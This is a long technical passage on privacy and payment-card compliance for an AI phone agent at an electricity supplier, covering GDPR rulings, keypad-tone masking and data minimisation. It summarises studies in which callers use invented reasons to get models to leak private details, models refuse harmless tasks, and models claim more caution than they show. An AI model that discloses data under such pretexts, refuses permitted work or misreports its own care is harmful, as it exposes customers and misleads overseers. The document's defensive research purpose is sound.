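A company can also analyze a voice without trying to identify the speaker. Budapest Bank did this with recordings of customer service calls, and in February 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined it 250 million forints, or about €650,000. The authority's account, *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), appeared on the EDPB's website.

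The bank recorded every customer service call. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated the customers' emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees used the ranking to decide whom to call back. The bank stored the results with the recordings for 45 days. According to the law firm CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*, the bank did this to monitor call quality, prevent complaints, rate employees' work and make employees more efficient.

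The authority came across the analysis while examining the bank in another matter, and opened an investigation in 2021. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) reports that the investigation covered May 2018 to September 2021. The bank hadn't told customers about the analysis, and its system had no technical way for them to object. According to the authority, the bank knew this when it planned the system.

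The bank had acknowledged in its impact assessment that the analysis used AI and posed a high risk to customers' fundamental rights. It had also written an assessment of its legitimate interests. But neither document contained anything that reduced the risk, and the safeguards they listed, such as informing customers and letting them object, didn't exist in practice. The authority found breaches of the rules on lawfulness, purpose limitation, transparency, the right to object and data protection by design and by default. It ordered the bank to stop analyzing emotions, and allowed the rest of the processing to continue only if the bank brought it into line with the GDPR.

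A voice agent that estimates a caller's mood during the call and stores nothing could have the same faults as the bank's system, whose fairly short 45-day storage period wasn't the main problem. The supplier would still need a legitimate purpose, a legal basis for it, a notice to callers and a way to switch the detector off for anyone who objects. The EDPB says data minimization should prevent, for example, analysis of a user's voice for signs of their mental state or a possible disease. An agent that needs to detect anger can usually do so from the caller's words.

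The case is a limited precedent because it is one national authority's decision about software that analyzed conversations between people, and authorities in other countries don't have to follow it. A supplier that told its callers about mood detection and let them refuse would be in a stronger position than the bank, though it would still have to show that it needed the information.

### Controllers, processors and the model provider's own purposes

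In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank lets customers manage their accounts through another company's voice assistant. The bank is the controller of that service and the assistant's maker is its processor, even though the maker runs the technology and sets many of the technical conditions.

By the same reasoning, the electricity supplier is the controller, and the platform and other companies that handle the call on its behalf are its processors. Under Article 28, the supplier needs a contract that limits them to acting on its instructions, and the platform needs the supplier's permission to bring in further companies. When the service ends, they have to delete or return the data. If any of them handle the data outside the European Economic Area, the supplier has to make sure it stays protected there.

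A processor that uses data for its own purposes becomes the controller for that use. In a variation on the bank example, the EDPB treats the assistant's maker as the controller when it uses customers' requests to improve its own speech recognition. A provider's promise not to train on customers' data therefore matters for its legal role as well as for privacy.

The model provider's role is less clear for misuse logs, such as the ones OpenAI keeps by default. If a provider decides for itself to keep these logs to enforce its own policies, it looks like a controller for them, whatever the contract calls it. The supplier would then be giving health data to another controller, and would need a legal basis and an Article 9 exemption for that too. The supplier can avoid the question by arranging for the provider not to keep logs, or by keeping mentions of dialysis out of the prompts.

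Callers can't see any of this, so the supplier has to tell them. The EDPB points to call centers, which announce that they are recording and direct callers to a privacy policy. Any spoken notice should be short and clear, and callers should be able to hear it again. It has to match what the software does. A caller who hears "We may record this call for quality purposes" doesn't learn that an AI model is interpreting their words or that a detector is estimating their mood.

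### A model provider that receives only placeholders

The supplier's software can replace the caller's name and account number with placeholders before sending the transcript to the model. The model provider then receives a sentence such as "This is NAME, I'd like to pay the €120 on ACCOUNT", and the supplier keeps the table that links the placeholders to the real values. The GDPR calls this pseudonymization. The EU Court of Justice's judgment of 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* largely determines whether the provider is still handling personal data.

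The case began with the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments to help it decide whether to compensate them. It passed pseudonymized comments to the consulting firm Deloitte without having told the people who wrote them. Several complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions and found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, but the Court of Justice later set aside the lower court's judgment, according to the CJEU's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025).

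The Court held that pseudonymized data isn't automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. According to the law firm Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*, it depends on whether the recipient could identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The comments did relate to the people who wrote them, because they expressed personal opinions. The duty to disclose recipients is judged from the controller's viewpoint when it collects the data, as Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it should have told them that Deloitte would receive their data.

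The judgment concerned the separate data protection law for EU institutions. That law defines personal data and pseudonymization in the same words as the GDPR, so the reasoning also matters for private companies, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

Little changes for the electricity supplier. Because it holds the table, the transcript is still personal data for the supplier, and the mention of dialysis is still health data. The supplier also still has to tell callers that a model provider receives their words, even if the provider can't identify the callers.

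The model provider could benefit more, because text with placeholders isn't personal data for the provider if it receives nothing else and has no reasonable means of identifying the caller. This condition is hard to meet in practice. A provider that also transcribes the call, or that runs a speech-to-speech model, has the caller's voice and original words. Even in a cascade, "I'm on home dialysis in the last house before the lighthouse" could identify someone without naming them.

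Replacement software will also miss some names. If it misses a name in 10 of 1,000 calls, the provider holds personal data from those 10 calls and doesn't know which they are. The supplier would be wise to sign a processor contract anyway and to treat placeholders as a way of reducing harm. Article 25 names pseudonymization as an example of data protection by design, so it counts toward the supplier's GDPR compliance whether or not the law applies to the provider.

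### Impact assessments, access and erasure

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before a company starts processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The EDPB considers it very likely that voice assistants need one, because they may involve new technology, large-scale monitoring, sensitive data and vulnerable people. The electricity agent meets several of these criteria. For example, households are on the priority register because they are vulnerable. In the assessment, the supplier has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, assess the risks and set out measures against them. If a high risk remains, the supplier must consult the data protection authority before starting.

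*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a report on large language models, offers a method for this kind of work. The first of its three worked examples is a chatbot that answers customers' questions, which has much in common with a voice agent apart from the audio. The EDPB commissioned the report at the request of the Croatian data protection authority, but Barberá is an outside expert and the report doesn't necessarily reflect the EDPB's official position, so following it doesn't guarantee that an authority will be satisfied.

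Callers can ask for a copy of their data, and the supplier normally has a month to respond. The EDPB expects the copy to include recordings and transcripts in a common format. It considers a list of past interactions insufficient because such a list usually shows only part of what the company processed. For the electricity call, the response should also include the call summary, the relevant parts of the trace and any estimate of the caller's mood. A supplier that stores traces by session number, with no link to the customer's account, may struggle to find them. But it shouldn't keep more data just to prepare for such requests. The EDPB warns against using the right of access to get around minimization and storage limits.

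Some records can remain after an erasure request. In an EDPB example, someone orders a product by voice and then asks for deletion. The assistant's provider may delete the recording, but the purchase remains valid, and the shop may keep the records that the law requires. The electricity supplier would delete the recording and transcript but keep the record of the €120 payment. If the caller withdraws consent to the medical note, the supplier must delete that too, unless another exemption covers it. The household may then lose priority service.

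The supplier must also pass the request on to the companies that hold copies for it. Anonymizing the recordings is rarely a workable substitute for deletion, since both the voice and the words can reveal who is speaking. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 separately covers models already trained on personal data.

### The Digital Omnibus proposals

The European Commission proposed changes to several of these rules in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The GDPR amendments are not in force, although the part of the package that amends the AI Act is.

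The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data so that information wouldn't count as personal for one company just because another could identify the person. This would have given model providers that receive placeholders a stronger argument that the GDPR doesn't apply to them. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected. Wiewiórowski warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

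On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed their negotiating position in the Council of the EU. They kept the current definition and added wording on pseudonymization and on when a person is identifiable. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they also supported simpler rules for handling "unfounded or excessive" requests and, in some low-risk situations, for the duty to inform people. The Council added safeguards to a proposed exemption for sensitive data in biometric verification and in the development and operation of AI systems. Depending on the final text, that exemption could affect voiceprint checks and the treatment of health data that callers mention to an agent.

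The Council would also let companies rely on legitimate interests to train AI on personal data, but people would have the right to object. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) calls this legal basis shaky. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position.

The Council and the European Parliament can begin negotiations only when the Parliament has a position. *Ranking* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, reports that members of the Parliament tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and e-Privacy rules. In October, Rudl reported that the Parliament expected to agree its position in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December 2026 that the Parliament had paused its talks because of divisions within the EPP, its largest political group.

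## Taking card details without the agent hearing them

Most of the payment card rules can stop applying to a voice agent if card numbers never reach it. Companies usually keep the numbers from the agent by asking callers to type them on the phone keypad and intercepting the key presses on the way. The interception is necessary because each key makes a tone that identifies it. According to the PCI Security Standards Council, trained listeners can recognize a number from its tones, and anyone with the right equipment can convert the tones back into digits. A call recording that includes the tones therefore contains the card number.

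Call centers use keypad-tone masking to keep human employees from hearing card numbers. The caller types the number on the phone's keypad, and the system replaces the tones with a flat or random sound. The employee stays on the line and sees asterisks on the screen showing how many digits the caller has typed. The method also works for a voice agent, as long as the masking happens before the audio reaches the agent.

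### How a key press becomes a digit

Each key on a phone keypad plays two tones at once. The low tone depends on the key's row and the high tone on its column. This system is called dual-tone multi-frequency (DTMF).

| | 1,209 Hz | 1,336 Hz | 1,477 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| **697 Hz** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **770 Hz** | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **852 Hz** | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| **941 Hz** | * | 0 | # |

The card number in the electricity call starts with a 4 and a 1, which share a high tone of 1,209 hertz (cycles per second). Only their low tones differ, at 770 hertz for the 4 and 697 hertz for the 1.

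A detector cuts the sound into short blocks and compares each block with a reference wave at each of the seven frequencies to measure how strong that frequency is. A matching tone gives a high score, while other sounds mostly cancel out. If one low and one high frequency are clearly stronger than the rest for long enough, the detector identifies the key. The masking device passes the digit to the payment provider and sends a flat sound to the agent.

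The replacement sound must not depend on the digit. If the device played one sound for every 4 and another for every 1, anyone who worked out which sound matched which digit could recover the card number from a recording.

The detector also needs time to recognize a key. The low tones of the 4 and the 1 differ by 73 cycles per second, so they drift a full cycle apart in 1/73 of a second, or about 14 milliseconds. A detector needs roughly that long to distinguish them, and most take longer to avoid false alarms. If the device passes the sound on until the detector reports a key, the start of each tone gets through, which the Council calls "DTMF bleed". The detector may have recognized the key from that leaked part alone, so other software could too, and sixteen such fragments would reveal the whole card number. The device can prevent this by delaying all outgoing sound by slightly more than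 the detection time, so that it can replace each tone from the beginning. Callers would hardly notice a delay of a few hundredths of a second.

On internet phone lines, equipment often removes the tone of a key press and instead sends a data packet that identifies the key and how long the caller held it down. Some lines carry both the tone and the packet. Masking the audio doesn't affect the packets, so the masking system has to intercept them separately.

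Voice platforms can also pass the digits on as text, as they do on calls connected to GPT-Live. Twilio's *Getting and sending WebSocket messages* describes a similar message, which Twilio sends to an AI application for each key press if the developer has turned on key detection. A company that relies on masking therefore has to check for card data in every form, including sound, packets and application messages.

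### Masking by a provider or on the company's premises

When a service provider does the masking, it receives the call before the company does. It separates the voice from the key presses, forwards the masked call to the company, and sends the card details to the payment provider over a secure connection. The service provider can be a phone company, a payment company or a specialist. The company's phone system never receives the digits, so it may be out of scope for the payment card rules.

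When masking happens on the company's premises, the tones enter its network intact. The masking device and the session border controller (the gateway through which internet calls enter the network) are in scope, and the phone switch behind them may be too. The company has to configure and patch these devices and secure any remote access to them. The Council also advises checking the signal regularly for bleed.

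Most AI voice agents run in the cloud, which limits the use of an on-premises masking device. If the telephone provider sends calls straight to the agent platform, the calls never pass through the company's building. The telephone provider, or a specialist company between it and the platform, then has to do the masking.

In both arrangements, the company doesn't have to encrypt recordings that contain only flat tones, once it has verified that nobody can convert those tones back into digits. The recorder may still be in scope if it connects to systems that hold card data. The service provider that captures the digits is always in scope.

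### How an AI agent starts a secure capture

Telnyx is both a telephone provider and an AI agent platform, so it can intercept key presses before they reach its own agents. Telnyx's *Pay over Voice* describes a payment tool, still in beta, that developers can add to an agent. When the model calls the tool, Telnyx takes over the call, and an automated voice asks for the card number, expiry date, postal code and security code in turn. Before the first question, Telnyx silences its recordings and transcriptions and stops logging key presses. It also stops sending the agent the caller's voice and key presses. The agent receives only a progress event with masked card data after each step and a final event with the result.

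Twilio has a similar function called Pay, but its agent service has to hand over the call first. The company's application sends a message to end the agent's session. Twilio then requests instructions from the application, which responds with the command to run Pay. Pay collects the card details from the keypad and sends them to the payment company. It then sends the application the result and the card's last four digits, along with a confirmation code if the card was charged or a payment token if the card was only saved.

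The agent can't receive anything while Twilio captures the card details because its session has ended. To continue the conversation afterward, the application has to start a new session and supply the earlier history. Shuttle, a company that connects Twilio and Telnyx calls to payment companies, confirms that customers have to program the return to the agent themselves.

In another Twilio product, the agent stays on the line. Twilio's *Payments subresource* describes how the agent requests one item at a time and talks the caller through typing it. The agent can't hear the tones and receives only a masked number or an error such as "invalid-card-number". Twilio wrote this description for human agents, so a company using the product with an AI agent should first confirm that Twilio also withholds the text messages that report key presses.

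Twilio requires customers who take card payments to turn on a setting called PCI Mode, which redacts the captured details. Twilio's *Payment Card Industry Programmable Voice workflows* warns that they can't turn it off for that account. It also says that Twilio keeps recordings made in this mode for a year by default, so a company that doesn't need them that long has to delete them itself to comply with the GDPR.

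Twilio's *ConversationRelay Payment Card Industry (PCI) Compliance* (April 2026) announced that its AI agent service supports PCI DSS-compliant payment workflows if the business using it chooses compliant speech providers. When callers speak their card numbers, the business's application and its model provider still receive them as text, so this compliance doesn't make it safe to take card numbers by voice.

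Amazon Connect, Amazon's call center service, encrypts the digits instead. AWS re:Post's *How do I capture a credit card number in Amazon Connect* explains the setup. The business creates a pair of keys and uploads the public one, which Amazon Connect uses to encrypt the card number the caller types. The payment company keeps the private key needed to decrypt it, and the rest of the call flow handles only the encrypted version. The tones are still in the audio, so the business has to suspend recording during the capture. It also has to delete the encrypted security code once the bank has answered.

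### The electricity payment step by step

The table shows how the electricity payment moves through Telnyx's design. The amount is $120 instead of €120 because Telnyx currently lists US dollars as the only currency for Pay.

| Step | Agent receives | Telnyx recorder stores | Payment provider receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller asks to pay the bill | The caller's words | The caller's words | Nothing |
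| Agent calls the payment tool | No more sound or key presses from the caller | Silence from here on | Nothing |
| Caller types the card number | Card type (Visa) and xxxxxxxxxxxx1111 | Silence | Nothing |
| Caller types the expiry date, postal code and security code | Expiry date, postal code and "xxx" | Silence | Nothing |
| Telnyx submits the payment | Nothing new | Silence | $120, 4111 1111 1111 1111, 123, expiry date and postal code |
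| Payment provider approves the payment | "Success", a payment reference and the last four digits | The conversation again | Its own record of the payment |

The agent can now tell the caller that the payment from the card ending in 1111 went through, and give them the reference. When the caller asks for priority service, the model's context contains no full card number or security code that the agent could repeat later in the call.

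The agent receives the expiry date and postal code unmasked, although it needs neither to confirm the payment. Twilio also leaves both visible and says the expiry date is not PCI data. But the Council lists it as cardholder data, although the rule on making stored data unreadable applies only to the card number. Where the supplier's software controls what enters the context, it should leave out both.

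The design also depends on the supplier's settings. Telnyx can silence its own recordings, but not those that another company makes earlier in the call's path. If a developer enters a web address for the payment provider that begins with "http" instead of "https", Telnyx accepts it and sends the card number and security code over the internet unencrypted.

The payment provider doesn't need to know about the caller's dialysis. Telnyx and Twilio both let companies add a description to each payment, and Twilio's example contains a call identifier and a phone number. An account reference would be enough for the electricity bill.

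### Separate payment lines

If the agent's platform can't block key presses, the company can transfer the caller to a separate automated payment line. LiveKit's *Handling payments with PCI compliance* includes sample code in which the model calls a transfer tool and the software has the telephone provider redirect the call to the payment line. The caller has to leave the agent's session before typing any digits.

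LiveKit describes transferring the call as the only compliant way to take keypad payments. That is true if the keypad tones would otherwise reach LiveKit, but a provider that masks them earlier in the call's path would make the transfer unnecessary.

Transferring the call interrupts the conversation. The caller in the electricity example still wants priority service after paying, so the supplier would have to build a way to return the call to the agent. A simpler solution is for the agent to handle priority service first and transfer the caller at the end.

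### Payment links

With a payment link, the caller types the card details into a web page instead of the phone's keypad. In LiveKit's example, one tool creates a payment page through a payment company such as Stripe and texts the link to the caller. The agent stays on the line while the caller pays. A second tool then checks with the payment company whether the payment is complete or still pending. The card details go from the caller's browser to the payment company without passing through the phone call.

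The model writes the amount and phone number into LiveKit's tool call, so one misheard digit in the phone number could send the caller's bill to a stranger. It would be safer for the supplier's software to take the amount from the billing system and the phone number from the customer's account.

The Council compares sending these links to a web shop redirecting customers to another company's payment page. The supplier still has to assess how the link affects its scope and protect the link against tampering. Callers have to judge whether the link is genuine, which is difficult when scammers send similar messages. The agent can help by telling them the web address and the exact amount before the text arrives.

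In Europe, a caller who pays through a link may also have to approve the payment in a banking app. According to Shuttle, the EU's rules on strong customer authentication apply to link payments but not to keypad payments, which count as telephone orders. The extra check makes fraud harder but adds a step that can fail. A caller on a landline without a smartphone may not be able to use the link at all.

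### Callers who read the number aloud

Some callers will say their card number even if the agent asks them to type it. During a Telnyx capture, the agent receives no sound from the caller, so a spoken number doesn't reach it. PCI Pal, which sells secure payment capture to call centers, lets the caller's voice through so that the agent can help if the caller gets stuck, but any spoken digits go through as well. PolyAI's *Stripe* recommends PCI Pal to customers whose AI agents take cards by phone, so this trade-off affects voice agents too.

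None of these systems can keep a card number from the agent if the caller says it before the capture starts. LiveKit recommends instructing the model never to ask for or repeat card numbers, and to offer a secure link if a caller starts reading one out. But the model will already have received the digits by the time it can offer the link.

LiveKit's sample code therefore also searches each finished piece of transcript for sixteen digits and replaces them before the text reaches the model. This would catch 4111 1111 1111 1111 if the caller said it in one go, but not if the caller paused after each group and the speech recognition service returned four separate pieces. It would also miss fifteen-digit American Express numbers and all security codes. The supplier can reduce the problem by having the agent say, before the caller has the card in hand, that it will ask them to enter the number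 on the keypad.

### Callers who can't use the keypad

Some callers can't type on a phone keypad because of a disability or injury, and the Council notes that companies may have to accept spoken payments from them. In the electricity call, a caller connected to a dialysis machine may have only one free hand.

Some callers just need more time to key in their card details. Telnyx and Twilio wait only five seconds for each key press by default. Telnyx lets developers raise the limit to ten minutes, although a minute would probably be plenty.

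Callers who can't type at all need another way to pay, such as a payment link on a device they find easier to use. The company can also transfer them to an employee in a secure room, which the Council considers a valid way to handle exceptions. Twilio's reference for Pay lists the keypad as the only input, although Twilio's *How to Set Up a PCI Compliant Payment Workflow for Phone Payments* also mentions spoken input. A company that needs spoken input should test it before relying on it.

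AWS re:Post describes a design in which a separate voice bot takes spoken card numbers and a small program then encrypts them. It lists the program as in scope but omits the bot, which is also in scope because it processes the spoken digits. The design still keeps the number away from the main agent, which is a good reason to use it for the few callers who need it.

### Payments that fail

When a capture fails, the agent has to know why without receiving the card details. Telnyx distinguishes between whether the caller hung up, made too many typing errors or got an error from the payment provider, such as a declined card. Twilio also lets callers stop a capture by pressing the star key, and reports when they do.

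A caller whose payment fails may get frustrated and offer to read out the card number, so the agent's instructions should cover failed payments specifically. The agent can offer another secure capture, a different card or a payment link, but it shouldn't ask the caller for any digits.

A missing answer from the payment provider is harder to handle. By default, Telnyx treats the payment as failed after ten seconds, but the provider may have charged the card and answered too late. If the agent immediately starts another capture, the caller could pay the €120 twice. Before another capture starts, the supplier's software should check with the provider whether the card was charged, using the transaction number Telnyx sent with the request. Until that is confirmed, the agent should tell the caller that the result is unclear.

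### Interception in the wrong place

Masking fails if the agent receives the call before the masking device does. For example, a telephone provider might send one copy of the audio to the agent and another through the masking device to the recorder. The recording would contain only flat tones, so an assessor who listened to it would find nothing wrong, but the agent would have received every digit.

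Redacting the digits after the call doesn't help either. On the user forum of the agent platform Retell, lsuresh.pranavsoftso asked whether Retell's redaction settings were enough for card numbers typed on the keypad (*Does Retell's PII redaction + data_storage_setting satisfy PCI DSS*). A reply on the company's behalf said that Retell adds key presses to the model's chat history as text. Redaction runs only after the call, on the stored files, and Retell also keeps the original transcript. The reply recommended transferring callers to a certified payment line before they press any keys.

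A test call can uncover these mistakes. AWS re:Post suggests typing the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, checking that the recording is silent during the capture, and searching the transcripts for the number. With a voice agent, the supplier should also search the model's context, the trace and the application's logs. It should run a tone detector over the recordings too, because a text search can't find digits stored as tones. The supplier should repeat the test after every change of provider or settings, since any of these changes can expose card details again.

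### Payment tokens and single-use card numbers

A payment token lets the supplier charge a card again without asking for its number. The payment company stores the real number and gives the supplier the token in its place. When the same customer calls about next month's bill, Telnyx can charge the token and skip the keypad questions.

A thief who finds the payment token in a transcript normally can't use it in another shop. But an attacker who manipulates the agent could use it to make unwanted payments to the supplier, especially if the token is reusable, as Twilio's are by default. The supplier can keep the token in its billing system and let the agent refer to "the saved card ending in 1111". PCI SSC also suggests limiting how much and how often an AI system can spend, at which merchants and for how long. For a single bill, the supplier doesn't need a payment token, because a normal charge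 returns only a reference.

Some banks and card companies issue single-use card numbers, which stop working after one payment, so a thief who later finds one in a call recording can't use it. But most callers have ordinary cards, and the supplier usually can't tell from the digits which kind it has received, so it has to protect all card numbers the same way.

The card networks are building similar protections for AI assistants that shop on a customer's behalf. In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce, which both give the assistant a payment token instead of the real card number. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), a framework proposed by EMVCo, a standards body owned by the card networks, would record what the customer authorized an assistant to do, so that the companies handling the payment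 could check it.

These schemes keep the customer's card number from the customer's own assistant. An electricity supplier whose callers pay with physical cards still needs secure keypad capture, a separate payment line or a payment link.

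## Keeping other sensitive data out of the agent's context

Callers can type a card number on the keypad, but they have to say most other things aloud. In the electricity call, the agent needs the caller's answers to identity questions and a reason for priority service, and it may also look up the customer's record. All of this normally enters the model's context, where it can do harm during the call even if no company logs it.

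A cascade resends the conversation at every turn, so a remark about dialysis at turn 6 of a 20-turn call reaches the model provider 15 times. Tool use raises that number, because the software calls the model again with each tool result. With a speech-to-speech model, the remark is sent only once but stays in the context for the rest of the call.

### How details get out during a call

An agent can leak a detail most simply by saying it aloud, for example by reading out the address on file to someone who has only given a name. It can also copy a detail into a tool call that doesn't need it, or into a summary that another agent loads months later. A caller can try to manipulate the agent into revealing details.

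In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models resist such manipulation. They gave each model an invented user's profile and a task to do for that user, such as booking a restaurant table. An outside party then asked for one item from the profile, either plainly or with a made-up reason why sharing it had become appropriate. Google's Gemini Ultra withheld 94.4 percent of the items that were irrelevant to the task when asked plainly, but only 45.2 percent when given a made-up reason. GPT-4's rate fell from 93.8 to 31.4 percent.

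The researchers compare the attack to phishing. An agent can always refuse to reveal a password, but it has to mention an address or an illness in some conversations and not in others, so it has to judge the situation. The attacker exploits this by supplying false facts about the situation.

On a company's phone line, the caller is the untrusted party and may be posing as the customer. Newer models may be harder to fool than these, which date from 2023 and early 2024. But PCI SSC still tells companies to expect people to try to manipulate any public AI system in all kinds of ways, including to extract other users' details.

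### Why instructions are not enough

The easiest countermeasure is to instruct the model to use only what the task requires. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. The researchers gave web-browsing agents 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, a software development site and an online shop. They didn't try to trick the agents, but each task came with a chat, email thread or similar text that also contained private details irrelevant to the task, such as a divorce or an illness.

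GPT-4o leaked private details in 36.2 percent of the tasks. Adding instructions that explained what counts as sensitive and showed worked examples reduced leakage to 8.5 percent, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 45.5 to 41.5 percent. With the instructions, the six models still leaked private details in 6.1 to 17.9 percent of tasks. Their completion rates fell by 1.6 to 5.7 percentage points, mostly because agents refused harmless requests.

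Leaks were most common when the agent had to write a long text. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, though the instructions cut this to 18. A voice agent's call summaries and handover notes are probably its riskiest outputs for the same reason.

A supplier can't replace such tests by asking the model what it would share. GPT-4o mini scored 89 percent when asked whether sharing the details was acceptable, but it kept them private in only 54 percent of the tasks. The paper concludes that such questions make models look more careful than they are. However, its comparison seems to mistakenly use task completion rates instead of privacy scores. According to the privacy scores in the paper's main results, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were less careful than their answers suggested, GPT-4 Turbo was about as careful, and two Llama models were more careful.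 Because the answers can be wrong in either direction, the supplier should test complete calls.

*ToolMinimize* found a similar problem with tool calls when it tested three models on 20 everyday requests. Between 81 and 88 percent of the calls contained at least one unnecessary private detail. With explicit privacy instructions, the figure was still 36 percent for GPT-4o, 50 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 76 percent for Llama 3.3. Asked to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's panic attacks. These models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

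*GapLeak* (2026) reports that when web agents lack information they need for a task, they may turn to more sensitive sources that they can reach but aren't authorized to use. Instructions to use as little information as possible reduced disclosure only partly, and the agents completed fewer tasks. An electricity supplier should therefore remove tools that the agent doesn't need, instead of telling the model not to use them.

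### The identity check in two forms

Suppose the electricity supplier identifies callers by account number and date of birth. The table compares a careless version of the check with one that keeps the customer's record away from the model.

| Step | Careless form | Separated form |
|---|---|---|
| Caller gives an account number | The number enters the context | The number enters the context |
| Agent starts the check | A tool returns the whole record, with name, address, date of birth, payment history and the note "home dialysis" | The record stays in the customer database |
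| Caller gives a date of birth | The model compares it with the record | The model passes it to a tool, which compares it with the record |
| Result | The model decides whether the answer is right | The tool returns "match" or "no match" |
| If the caller is an impostor | The customer's whole record is in the context | Only the impostor's own answers are in the context |

In the careless form, an impostor only has to persuade the model to reveal the record in its context. The separated form prevents this by keeping the record out of the context, but the model could still proceed after a "no match". The supplier's software should therefore block all other account tools until the check succeeds, and it should record the success itself instead of relying on the model to report it.

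A tool that answers only yes or no can still leak information to someone who keeps guessing. An 80-year age range contains about 29,000 possible birth dates, but if the tool reports separately whether the year is right and whether the day and month are right, an attacker can test both at once and needs at most 366 guesses. The tool should give one answer for the whole date and lock after a few failures. It should count failures per account rather than per call, because an attacker can hang up and call again.

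Even with the separated check, a genuine customer's date of birth still enters the context when they say it aloud. To avoid this, the supplier can have callers type the date on the keypad and intercept the key presses, as with card numbers.

### Returning single fields

After the check, the agent still needs some facts from the record. To take the payment, it needs the amount due, so the tool should return only "€120". The supplier should be especially careful with free-text notes from earlier calls, because an employee may have typed a diagnosis into one, and a note can also contain text that manipulates the model.

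Bagdasarian and colleagues used a second language model, which they call a minimizer, to decide which fields each task needs. It receives the user's task and profile before the conversation starts, and passes on only the fields it considers necessary. The outside party never communicates with the minimizer, so it can't influence the choice. The table shows the results when that party gave made-up reasons for requesting data.

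| Model | Private items withheld, full profile | Private items withheld, with minimizer | Appropriate questions answered, full profile | Appropriate questions answered, with minimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 87.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.6% | 92.0% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 86.8% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Mistral Large | 34.8% | 90.9% | 96.4% | 89.6% |

The minimizer reduced the models' usefulness less when the outside party asked plainly, lowering the share of appropriate questions they answered correctly by between 0.7 percentage points for GPT-4 and 10.2 for Gemini Ultra. These results come from multiple-choice questions in the easier part of the test set. When Gemini Ultra faced manipulation and had to answer in its own words on the full set, the version with the minimizer withheld about 84 percent of the data it should have. Some of the remaining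 leaks came from inference, since an email address often reveals a name.

The minimizer also depended on a precise description of the task. When the researchers gave it only a general area, such as "recommendations", the share of private items it withheld fell from 96.8 to 68.6 percent, even without manipulation. Many phone calls start just as vaguely, for example with "I have a question about my account", so the supplier's software should release nothing from the record until the caller makes a specific request.

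Bagdasarian and colleagues considered using a fixed table of rules instead of a second model, but rejected it because a personal assistant handles too many kinds of tasks and data. An electricity supplier handles far fewer, so it can specify that a bill payment needs the amount due and that a question about priority service needs the customer's status on the register. Ordinary software can enforce these rules, and a caller cannot get an exception by arguing.

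The table won't cover every request. In the researchers' design, the agent asks the user to approve releasing an additional field. On a phone line, the person asking for the field may be an impostor, so an employee should decide instead.

### Placeholders that software fills in

Sometimes the agent has to use a value that should stay out of the model's context. To confirm where a letter will go, the model can write "We'll send it to ADDRESS", and the supplier's software can insert the real address before the sentence goes to speech synthesis. The speech synthesis provider still receives the address, but the model provider doesn't. The software can also insert the address into a tool call just before the tool runs.

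Placeholders need rules about where the software may fill them in. Without such rules, an impostor could get the address on file by asking the agent to read it back. The model would write "Your address is ADDRESS" without having received the address, and the software would insert the real one. The supplier could let the software fill in the placeholder in letters but not in speech, or in speech only after the identity check.

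Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, investigated how much personal detail a model can do without. They took real chatbot prompts with at least three personal details each and considered keeping each detail, making it more general ("a city in the US" instead of "New York"), or replacing it with a placeholder. A program started with the most heavily redacted version that seemed workable and gradually restored details until the answer was good enough. Software put the real values back into each answer before another model judged it.

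GPT-5 needed 5.7 percent of the details as written and 8.6 percent only in general form, and it did not need the other 85.7 percent. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model small enough to run on a phone, needed 69.7 percent as written. A supplier that runs a small model on its own machines to keep data in-house may therefore have to give that model more of the data.

The researchers' program can't protect a live call because it judges each redacted version against the answer to the full prompt, so the model has to receive everything first. The models were poor at identifying which details they needed and often generalized details that they could have removed, so asking a model is not a reliable shortcut. The supplier can instead run the comparison in advance on invented calls and write fixed rules based on the results.

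### A separate component for one answer

Placeholders don't help when software has to interpret what the caller says. For example, callers asked why they need priority service may describe a medical condition in many ways. The supplier can send that answer alone to a separate language model that has no tools and no access to the rest of the call. Software then accepts the model's output only if it is a value from a fixed list, such as "medical equipment", "reduced mobility", "other" or "unclear". The main agent receives that value instead of the caller's words.

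The fixed list also limits manipulation. If the caller's answer contains instructions meant to mislead the model, the worst result is a wrong category. A component that could return free text might pass on the caller's full answer, including the instructions. For other kinds of answers, software can similarly accept only a date or a number within a plausible range.

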